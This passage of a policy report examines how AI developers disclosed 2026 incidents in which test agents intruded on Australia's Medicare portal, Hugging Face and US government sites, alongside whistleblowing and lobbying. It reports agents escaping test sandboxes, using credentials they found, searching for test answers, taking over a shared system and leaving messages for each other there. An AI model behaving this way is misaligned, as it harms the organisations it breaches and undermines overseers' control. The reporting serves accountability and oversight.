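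Prime Minister Anthony Albanese first made the breach public on 24 September, at a press conference in New York. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long", and he set up a taskforce to review the hack and the government's procedures.

The first public account was incomplete. Albanese said that OpenAI's agents might have interacted with three other Australian sites, and Marles said those contacts appeared normal. By early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

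#### The hearing of 6 October

Parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable".

Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He told the committee that the company now thought it better to inform people "even with partial information", and to use channels that reach several parts of a government. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI had introduced immediate notification and regular updates, and was reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025.

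The committee also learned that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. The company was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that the company had found no incidents involving Australian government websites. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly Anthropic had searched its records.

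The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome this. The government is also considering whether the hack broke existing Australian law, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was much quicker to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face on the day it connected the attack to its agents, and it told the public a day later. But it was slow to notice what its agents were doing, and officials had already heard about the attack from someone else.

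Agents in a hacking test got onto the internet and went looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

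On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged activity on the company's research systems. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same attack. The police therefore had a complaint about an unknown attacker at least four days before OpenAI knew that the attacker was its own software. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

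It is unknown whether OpenAI itself told any government body before it told the public. Its first post on the attack (OpenAI, 2026) and its longer account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe its contacts with Hugging Face, a software supplier, outside investigators and its own board's safety committee, but neither mentions notifying a government. OpenAI may still have done so, since companies often brief officials without writing about it.

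#### The earlier warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have been and leaving messages for other agents on a shared system. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were again using that system as a message board. The on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the shared system had crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. Staff cleaned it up, and the tests resumed two days later.

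OpenAI concedes that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs. It also says that the leaders who handled the July crash did not grasp the significance of the message board, even though another team had seen agents using it in May. If that is right, a law requiring notice of known incidents would not have produced an earlier warning, because the people who might have given one did not recognize what the signs meant. A duty to report near misses might have led to one, since someone would have had to collect the separate observations in one place.

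Since the attack, OpenAI has set clearer rules on which teams must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The account of 26 August doesn't include a rule on when to contact a government.

#### Who checked the timeline

Almost all of these dates come from OpenAI. Three days after its first post, neither company had published the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI later asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour, but only their behaviour from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week includes most of the attack but not the warnings in May and June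 or anything OpenAI did after 13 July, so outsiders have not checked the parts of the timeline that matter most for judging how promptly the company acted.

### American government websites

Former US officials warned in August that autonomous agents might accidentally intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*). By then, OpenAI had documented such a case in Australia.

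On 25 September the public learned that OpenAI's agents had also behaved unexpectedly on American government sites that summer. One had used login details found online to get data from the Census Bureau. Others had posted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on an online forum. The information was already public in both cases, and OpenAI did not regard either as a breach. It had notified the agencies "in recent weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, which relays the New York Times. Without dates for the events or for OpenAI's discovery of them, outsiders cannot tell whether it notified the agencies promptly.

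It isn't clear who first disclosed the episodes. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) presents the news as a disclosure by OpenAI. The New York Times based its story on security researchers and a person familiar with the episodes, and OpenAI then confirmed parts of it. A company that knows a newspaper is about to publish has little to lose by announcing the same facts that day, so the date of an announcement can be a poor guide to how willingly the company made it.

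The most serious allegation came from Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI. It found that an agent apparently linked to OpenAI had attempted a crude attack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attack failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. OpenAI was still investigating. Transluce also found uncontrolled activity on sites belonging to the Justice Department and five states, some of which it could not firmly attribute to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian-language summary of an Associated Press report.

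Altman admitted that OpenAI had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked, and said it was dealing with the most severe first. Sorting by severity is reasonable for a company with more than 100 organisations to contact, but it means the company decides how serious an intrusion is for those affected. Although Marles thought the Medicare breach had a relatively minor impact, his government still wanted to know about it straight away.

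### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers disclosed breaches after the Hugging Face attack. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta disclosed breaches on 5 August. In September Google confirmed that breaches had occurred during a test in May.

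Some of these cases may share a cause. On 29 July Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, told OpenAI that it had mistakenly connected a practice exercise to the internet. The name of the exercise's fictional target happened to match a real domain, and OpenAI's model broke into the real website. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment. Anthropic made its announcement the next day, but the timing alone doesn't establish that it was describing the same tests.

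OpenAI published the Irregular case six days after hearing about it. The same post described UK AISI's live-internet runs, in which the institute spotted the misbehaviour on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. The institute is a government body with no commercial reason to delay, and it also took six days. A careful organisation may simply need about a week to establish what happened before notifying others.

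The timing of all these disclosures fits Jung and Kwon's prediction that an outside discovery will prompt companies to publish moderately bad results they had withheld. Anthropic's earliest breach was more than three months old when the public heard about it, and Google's was about four months old. But the attack on Hugging Face also gave every developer a reason to search its records, and a company that first found an old breach in late July would have published on the same dates. The dates on which the companies discovered their breaches would show which explanation is right, but the table lacks them for Anthropic, Meta and Google.

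#### A case in which the developer was not at fault

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic investigated over the following ten days, during which it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It published the report on 13 November, about two months after the discovery.

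Officials therefore heard well before the public did, which is the right order while spies are still active. Anthropic's account does not name the authorities or give the date the company first contacted them. Telling them was also relatively easy for Anthropic, because someone else had committed the offence and the company could present itself as having caught the offender. OpenAI, by contrast, had to tell Australia that its own software had broken in, and such a notice can become evidence in a lawsuit.

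### Why the delays happened

Late detection explains most of the delay in the Hugging Face case and perhaps 54 of the 83 days in the Medicare case. The company is still partly responsible for that delay, because a developer decides how closely to watch its agents. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

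Kwon said OpenAI needed the other 29 days to investigate. This explanation has some merit, because early notices do contain mistakes. OpenAI's first post on Hugging Face described one of the models involved as a "pre-release" model, and a week later the company corrected this, explaining that the model was a research prototype never meant for release. But OpenAI made that correction with little trouble, and the Medicare email contained few facts that would have taken a month to establish. The finding that no patient records were involved may have taken longest, and OpenAI could have sent it later.

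Misclassification is a less obvious explanation, and I think it accounts for more than the others do.

 

Agents had been writing messages to one another on a public wiki since 24 May. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's network, browsing as a person would, first appeared there on 21 June. The editing stopped the next day. This suggests somebody at OpenAI knew about the messages a month before the company said anything about Hugging Face. OpenAI later explained that it had historically treated misbehaviour by its models "largely as a research question", to be written up in publications such as system cards.

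Whether an incident is classed as security or research affects how soon officials are told, because only security teams have a routine for warning people. When OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that agents had exploited a vulnerability in a supplier's software, they told the supplier the next day. The Medicare email may have followed the same routine, which would explain why it read like a bug report. If an intrusion were treated as research, an official might learn of it months later from a paragraph in a system card.

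Legal caution is a plausible explanation for delay, but it is hard to prove from outside. OpenAI's lawyers helped draft the Medicare email, and the company hired some of its outside experts on Hugging Face to assist its lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement to keep an investigation's documents out of later court cases. Lawyers tend to delay notices, though they can also speed them up by pointing out that silence will look worse.

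The main evidence for deliberate concealment is the meeting of 1 September and the choice of inbox. The evidence against it is that OpenAI did write to Services Australia about a breach that the agency would probably never have found. But by September staying silent had become riskier, because the company was contacting many other organisations and outside researchers were finding traces of its agents.

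The chance of exposure seems to have affected how fast OpenAI moved. Hugging Face had already gone public, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI system in their records, so OpenAI could not have stayed anonymous for long. It came forward within a day. Nobody was looking for the intruder in the Medicare portal, and Services Australia waited at least 29 days to be told. Two cases can't establish a rule, and OpenAI may also have moved faster on the Hugging Face attack because it was far more serious.

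### Whether California received a report

California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53, the first American law on AI incidents, therefore did not require a Californian company to report the year's best-known AI incident. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or any other developer filed a report anyway. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it in 2024.

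OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That description fits the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare breach. It does not clearly cover the agent that used someone else's login to fetch public census data. Monitoring also helps officials only if the law requires companies to report what they find. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

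### The incidents nobody disclosed

The table includes only cases that somebody disclosed. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that what policymakers learn about such events depends on voluntary disclosure. It urges Congress to ask what rules OpenAI has for telling governments about them.

Measured delays are too short because they leave out incidents that officials haven't been told about. Suppose a company has ten incidents on 1 June. It tells officials about five of them after 30 days and three after 90 days, and never mentions the other two. A researcher who counts in mid-August will find five incidents and an average delay of 30 days. In December the researcher will find eight, with an average delay of about 53 days. The two incidents that the company never mentioned will not affect either average.

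It also makes comparisons between companies unreliable. OpenAI has the longest list of known incidents, but it is also spending more than $15 million a month to find them. A smaller developer could not afford that search and may not have kept the records to search through. It would then have no known incidents, and might sincerely believe there had been none. Even OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025.

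Whether an incident comes to light also depends on how closely the victim monitors its systems. Hugging Face's security team caught the agents at work, whereas the Medicare portal was an old system that nobody was watching closely. Incidents at poorly monitored organisations, which include many public bodies, are the least likely to be discovered unless the developer voluntarily reports them.

Officials could estimate how many incidents they are missing with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose a company reports 20 incidents, and outside researchers working separately find 10, of which 5 are also on the company's list. The company found half of the researchers' incidents, so it has probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 40. The two lists together contain 25, so about 15 are missing from both. The true number missing would probably be higher,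 because both lists are likely to include the conspicuous incidents and omit the less noticeable ones.

Transluce's work on government websites starts a second list, but the list is too short for this calculation, and some of its entries may involve other companies. Outside researchers can see only the traces that agents leave in public. Officials depend on the company's records, and on the employees who have read them, to learn of an intrusion that left no public trace.

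## Interviews and insider accounts of secrecy and influence

Employees can report an intrusion to a director, an official or a reporter, at some risk to their jobs. The public learned about one at OpenAI because two people spoke to the New York Times. Early in 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details about its technology from an online forum where staff discussed their latest work. According to the Times report, carried by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

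Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI told its employees about the hack in April 2023 but did not alert the FBI or other law enforcement. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the FBI is better able than a software company to find out who a hacker works for. Neither the British nor the American safety institute existed yet. Even today, California's SB 53 would probably not require a report, because the hacker took no model weights and injured nobody.

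Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, and said that the memo was not the reason. His dismissal gives him a motive to make OpenAI look careless, but the company confirmed the intrusion and said that it had told its board about it before he joined. It disputed his opinion of its security. No internal record of the decision not to tell the police has become public.

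William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, gave a Senate subcommittee a more specific warning in September 2024. He said there had been long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's best models, including GPT-4. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) reproduces the hearing in full. An auditor could check his claim against OpenAI's old access logs, but the senators could not, so they had to decide how far to believe him.

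### Contracts that discouraged talking

Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Of the insider claims, this one has the best documentary support, because Vox published the company's exit papers. Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. The Information reported that OpenAI has since removed the policy.

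Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. His refusal makes it hard to argue that he criticised the company for money, though it doesn't make his forecasts about AI correct.

In a letter to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dated 1 July 2024, "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate OpenAI's staff agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter alleged that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that they had to give up any reward for reporting a violation. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency,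 so such agreements could be illegal even if nobody enforced them.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) presented the allegations as established fact. It is a press release from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it is better evidence of what the complaint argued than of what the contracts said. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had obtained the letter, was more careful and told Altman that the agreements "may be stifling" employees who wanted to make protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024).

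OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. This only partly addressed the complaint, because a former employee who was free to criticise the company could still believe that a separate confidentiality clause barred them from contacting a regulator. The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding. The published exit papers confirm that OpenAI pressured departing staff to keep quiet, but they don't show that any employee withheld a particular fact from an official.

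### The right to warn, and the policies that followed

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments, and that not all of them could be relied on to do so voluntarily. They said ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

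The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against risk-related criticism and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. This last request was the most contentious because it would have let employees disclose some confidential information if they judged that the company had not listened.

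Eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names, according to Time. All of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. This is consistent with the fear of retaliation that the letter described, but readers could not judge what those people were in a position to know. The letter did not identify any test result or incident that a company had hidden. Anyone could verify its claim about weak legal duties by reading the law.

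A week earlier, OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its existing directors, as VentureBeat noted. Such a committee can make a company listen to warnings, but staff had asked for someone outside the company to receive them, which the committee did not provide.

Company policies have changed since then, though unevenly. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit that supports insiders, reported in a July 2025 campaign statement that OpenAI was the only frontier developer to have published its whistleblowing policy, which it did after the row over its exit agreements. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published theirs. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's safety framework lets employees raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies, but this might not cover an employee who thinks the company gave officials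 a misleading test report.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company responded to the initiative's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, and that other companies welcomed legal protections. The account of the letter comes from the initiative, which has not named the company, so the company cannot give its side and nobody can check whether the letter had another cause.

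The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast with the group's founder, reports that most of the frontier-company staff the group surveyed did not know whether their employer had a whistleblowing policy. About half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. The podcast's summary gives no sample size, and people who answer a whistleblower group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues. That bias would not obviously make them less informed about company policy, so the first result may be more reliable than the second.

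The second result suggests a problem that legal protection would not solve. A junior engineer may see one odd log entry and reasonably assume that someone senior has looked into it. A confidential adviser outside the company could help, but the engineer would first have to describe the log entry to them.

### Three dismissals in September 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Some of them had set their Signal chats with that researcher to delete messages automatically. OpenAI fired all three a week later, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

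OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators METR and Redwood Research during their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. He says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from the materials he shared, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

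Much of both accounts could be true. A researcher may share material for the sake of safety and still break a confidentiality rule, and a company may enforce a genuine rule more readily against staff it finds troublesome. OpenAI's policy, the messages and a written statement of the grounds would help settle the matter, but none is public, and some of the messages have presumably been deleted automatically.

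The case is also difficult because the chats concerned new model designs, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The three had warned colleagues that these designs could make AI systems harder to understand and control. But an evaluator who doesn't know how a model works may be unable to tell whether its written reasoning is a good guide to what it is doing. Anthropic's agreement with METR similarly gives evaluators "employee-like access" but excludes model architectures. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from a pilot inside the company.

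Aschenbrenner has described his own dismissal similarly, saying the supposed leak was a safety document he had sent to outside researchers for comment. If staff can lose their jobs over contact with evaluators the company invited in, they will probably be at least as cautious with officials. The three researchers said they feared the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety, which OpenAI disputes. California's whistleblower law probably wouldn't have covered the chats, since it protects disclosures to certain officials and people within the company. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

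OpenAI's documents partly support another insider claim from the same week. According to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, the New York Times reported on 29 September that employees had raised concerns with executives about weak security and monitoring before agents escaped from tests. OpenAI had already conceded in August that it responded too slowly to warning signs and had left a monitoring tool off. Its account does not establish that anyone took those concerns to executives, which would matter most to a regulator deciding whom to blame.

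### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October the New York City Council heard from three former employees of AI companies: Kokotajlo; Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before; and Alex Turner, previously of Google DeepMind. It also heard from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which agreed to send witnesses only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to its speaker, Julie Menin. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reported that Meta had agreed to come and that SpaceXAI, the company that includes xAI, stayed away even after a subpoena.

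Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path, and that the companies were moving fast and planning to fix problems later. His time at Anthropic makes him a good witness to how people there work, but it is much weaker support for his estimate of the odds of losing control, on which his former colleagues disagree. Published accounts of the hearing do not mention any specific fact that a company had kept from the government.

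The company witnesses testified under oath, so they risked a penalty for lying but not for saying they didn't know. Menin asked each of them to quantify the worst-case risk. "I don't know," replied Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, who added that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The answer was probably honest, since nobody has a reliable way to calculate the figure.

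Her answer about the three dismissals was less useful to the council. Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that she said she had not been involved and did not know whether OpenAI had fired the researchers for sharing information, but that the company had strong policies against retaliation. A company that chooses its own witness can send someone who truthfully doesn't know, so councillors who want an answer about a particular decision have to ask for the person who made it.

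Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reports that before the hearing, Menin invited current and former staff to come forward, publicly or in confidence. The council is also considering a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of any fine. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. They concluded that reporting programmes work better with financial rewards, protection, anonymity, advice for people deciding whether to report, and enough staff to handle the reports.

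The size of the fine limits what such a reward can do. If the city copied the state's $1 million limit for a first violation and paid 30%, the top rate in the SEC's reward programme, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000. A senior researcher could have many times that amount in company shares. Beri and Baker's evidence also comes from people who came forward, so it can explain their motives but can't show how many others stayed silent.

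### What policy experts said about influence

Interviewers can ask about ordinary dealings with officials, which seldom produce a whistleblower. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines regulatory capture in the United States. It draws on 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, three people from EU think tanks and one from a British think tank. The other six interviews were with people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

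They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which industry can influence policy, asked for additions, and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews | Examples that interviewees gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Offering a company's own safety policy as the model for a law; warning that rules would help China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
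| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research; supplying computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data; publicising favourable uses |
| Influence through status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to famous chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

The counts are only a rough guide to importance. Academic capture came up in just one more interview than information management, and a channel can come up often because it is easy to see. Giving people a list also encourages them to recognise the items on it. The researchers looked for public records to support what they heard. They cite two counts, in which industry employed 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023 and accounted for 77% of the registered AI meetings of senior European Commission members. Those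 records support the claim that companies had more access than their critics, but they don't include what anybody said.

Information management most directly affects what officials know. One interviewee described companies that answer government inquiries slowly or incompletely. Another pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 confirms this, since the company openly declined to describe the model's size or training data. Interviewees also described companies choosing flattering examples of responsible practice to show policymakers. Milgrom's theory predicts this behaviour when an official has time to examine only a few items, but an interviewee's impression cannot show what the company left out.

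A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else in the room, and that a legislator who accepts those terms tends to lose. More experts in government should help, but the staffer thought that technical staff made congressional offices somewhat less likely to support the most extreme rules. Companies also sometimes pay for such posts, so an office can gain both expertise and industry influence from the same appointment.

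Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed the classic form of capture, in which large companies seek strict rules to keep out small ones. One economist thought the cost of training a model already kept small companies out. But the panel included no developers, so it was unlikely to include many people who feared excessive regulation, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random. They also left out how industry influence can benefit the public.

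They recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, and research funding that doesn't come from AI companies. They also want consumer and civil society groups involved before officials draft a proposal, stricter ethics rules for officials who move to industry, and reporting requirements that let governments verify what companies tell them. Most interviewees doubted that transparency alone would do much. One expected compulsory disclosure of lobbyists' meetings to be only slightly effective, presumably because register entries seldom record what the lobbyist asked for.

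### Capture in the news

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of influence, from lobbying and private meetings to retaliation against whistleblowers, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three AI summits.

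Lobbying appeared in ten of the researchers' 25 articles but in only about two of the 75 from Reuters, so the choice of articles made a large difference. Interviewees in 2024 had named advocacy in 13 of 17 interviews. Either critics of the industry notice lobbying that isn't very important, or reporters seldom see lobbying. Reporters plausibly miss private meetings, in which case a count of news stories greatly underestimates how many there are.

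Applying the list was also hard. Two people read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly agreed on 44 and had no mechanisms in common for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped cases they couldn't agree on. Some of the mechanisms, such as disregarding copyright law, may be serious misconduct, but they are not capture if they don't change any official's decision.

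Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture occurs, yet they call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. The 249 instances are a useful catalogue of what an investigator might look for, but they can't establish how urgent the problem is.

### The people who handle the disclosures

Companies' compliance staff and the officials who receive their reports would be the best witnesses to what developers tell officials. No interview study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have sampled more than a few people from either group. The closest is Bertelsmann Stiftung's *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, a study of the EU AI Act based on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, start-ups, trade associations and civil society groups. Its policy brief of the same name reports that participants had broadly positive views of the Act as a step towards trustworthy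 AI.

Most companies that use or sell AI in Europe have never trained a frontier model, so their approval is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google regards the EU AI Office. Some participants also let the researchers quote them by name, which gives companies a reason to soften any criticism of a law that binds them.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's AIWI survey could reach people closer to the subject. It is anonymous and open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta, and the group takes steps to verify that respondents work there. The organisers promise not to rank employers, which removes one reason for respondents to flatter or punish a company but also prevents readers from comparing companies.

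Confidentiality limits what developers and institutes can disclose, but researchers could still ask both for facts that reveal no secrets, such as when a model arrived, how many days the testers had it and whether anyone refused a request. If they asked both the same questions about the same model, they could check each set of answers against the other.

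## The record of informal dealings between companies and officials

Neither developers nor institutes routinely disclose their everyday contacts, so outsiders have to reconstruct them from lobbying filings, ministers' meeting lists, letters and news reports. The law requires some of these records, but most of the revealing details come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously and wanted their own side's version told.

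### Lobbying and meetings

Companies that lobby the US federal government file quarterly reports of their spending, the subjects they raised and the agencies they contacted. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000. For 2025, each reported about $3 million. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent more than $24 million in 2024.

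Lobbying spending is a poor measure of influence. Anthropic roughly quadrupled its spending in 2025, and the Pentagon blacklisted it in early 2026. A company may also spend more because it is in trouble. Lobbying filings don't identify the official contacted, the date or what anyone said. A chief executive who occasionally phones a cabinet secretary doesn't have to register, because a lobbyist is generally someone who spends at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying.

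British ministers publish quarterly lists of their meetings with outside organisations, with a few words on the purpose of each. The lists show that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, dined with Sam Altman in March and April 2025. The Guardian later reported that the two had discussed giving everyone in Britain the paid version of ChatGPT, which might have cost £2 billion. Kyle reportedly never took the idea seriously. It does not appear in the lists, which also omit working-level contacts between UK AISI's testers and the companies.

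Companies declare their yearly lobbying budgets in the EU's transparency register, where Meta recently reported about €10 million, and senior Commission officials publish their meetings. A document request produced more useful evidence than the register did. It uncovered a paper, published by Time in June 2023, that OpenAI had sent the Commission the previous September. In it, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk. Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation at the time. The text that the European Parliament then approved did not treat such systems as inherently high-risk, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for this, so OpenAI's effect is unclear.

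Companies sometimes announce their meetings with officials. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that Amodei met Trump administration officials and senators from both parties in December 2025 to repair Anthropic's relations with the White House. A spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive" and listed AI policy and export controls among the subjects. The statement doesn't show whether Amodei told anyone anything new about the company's models.

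Amodei had a lot to repair in his relationship with the Trump administration. Three months earlier, Altman and other executives had praised Trump at a White House dinner while Amodei stayed in California, according to Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*. Amodei had once compared Trump to a feudal warlord, and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, regarded Anthropic as part of a network of "doomers" who wanted heavy regulation.

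### Staff who move between companies and government

UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, the first head of AI safety at the American institute, had led research at OpenAI. People also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, joined the company the same year as a part-time adviser, on condition that he not lobby the British government for it until two years after he left office. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 California report on frontier AI policy, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

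The case for hiring from developers is that few people have trained a frontier model, and nearly all of them learned how at a handful of companies. Someone who has trained one can tell which experiment is missing from a report and knows what the company would have logged. An office without such staff depends on developers to explain their own results.

One objection to hiring officials from AI companies is that they may still hold shares in a company they assess. Selling the shares mostly solves that problem, but it doesn't remove friendships, shared assumptions or the hope of going back. OpenAI could also reasonably hesitate to show an unreleased model to someone who worked for Anthropic last month. Officials can stand aside from cases involving a former employer, but only about five companies matter, so a director who does this misses much of the job. Long waiting periods before officials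 start are not much better, because knowledge of how to train these models goes out of date quickly.

#### Collin Burns

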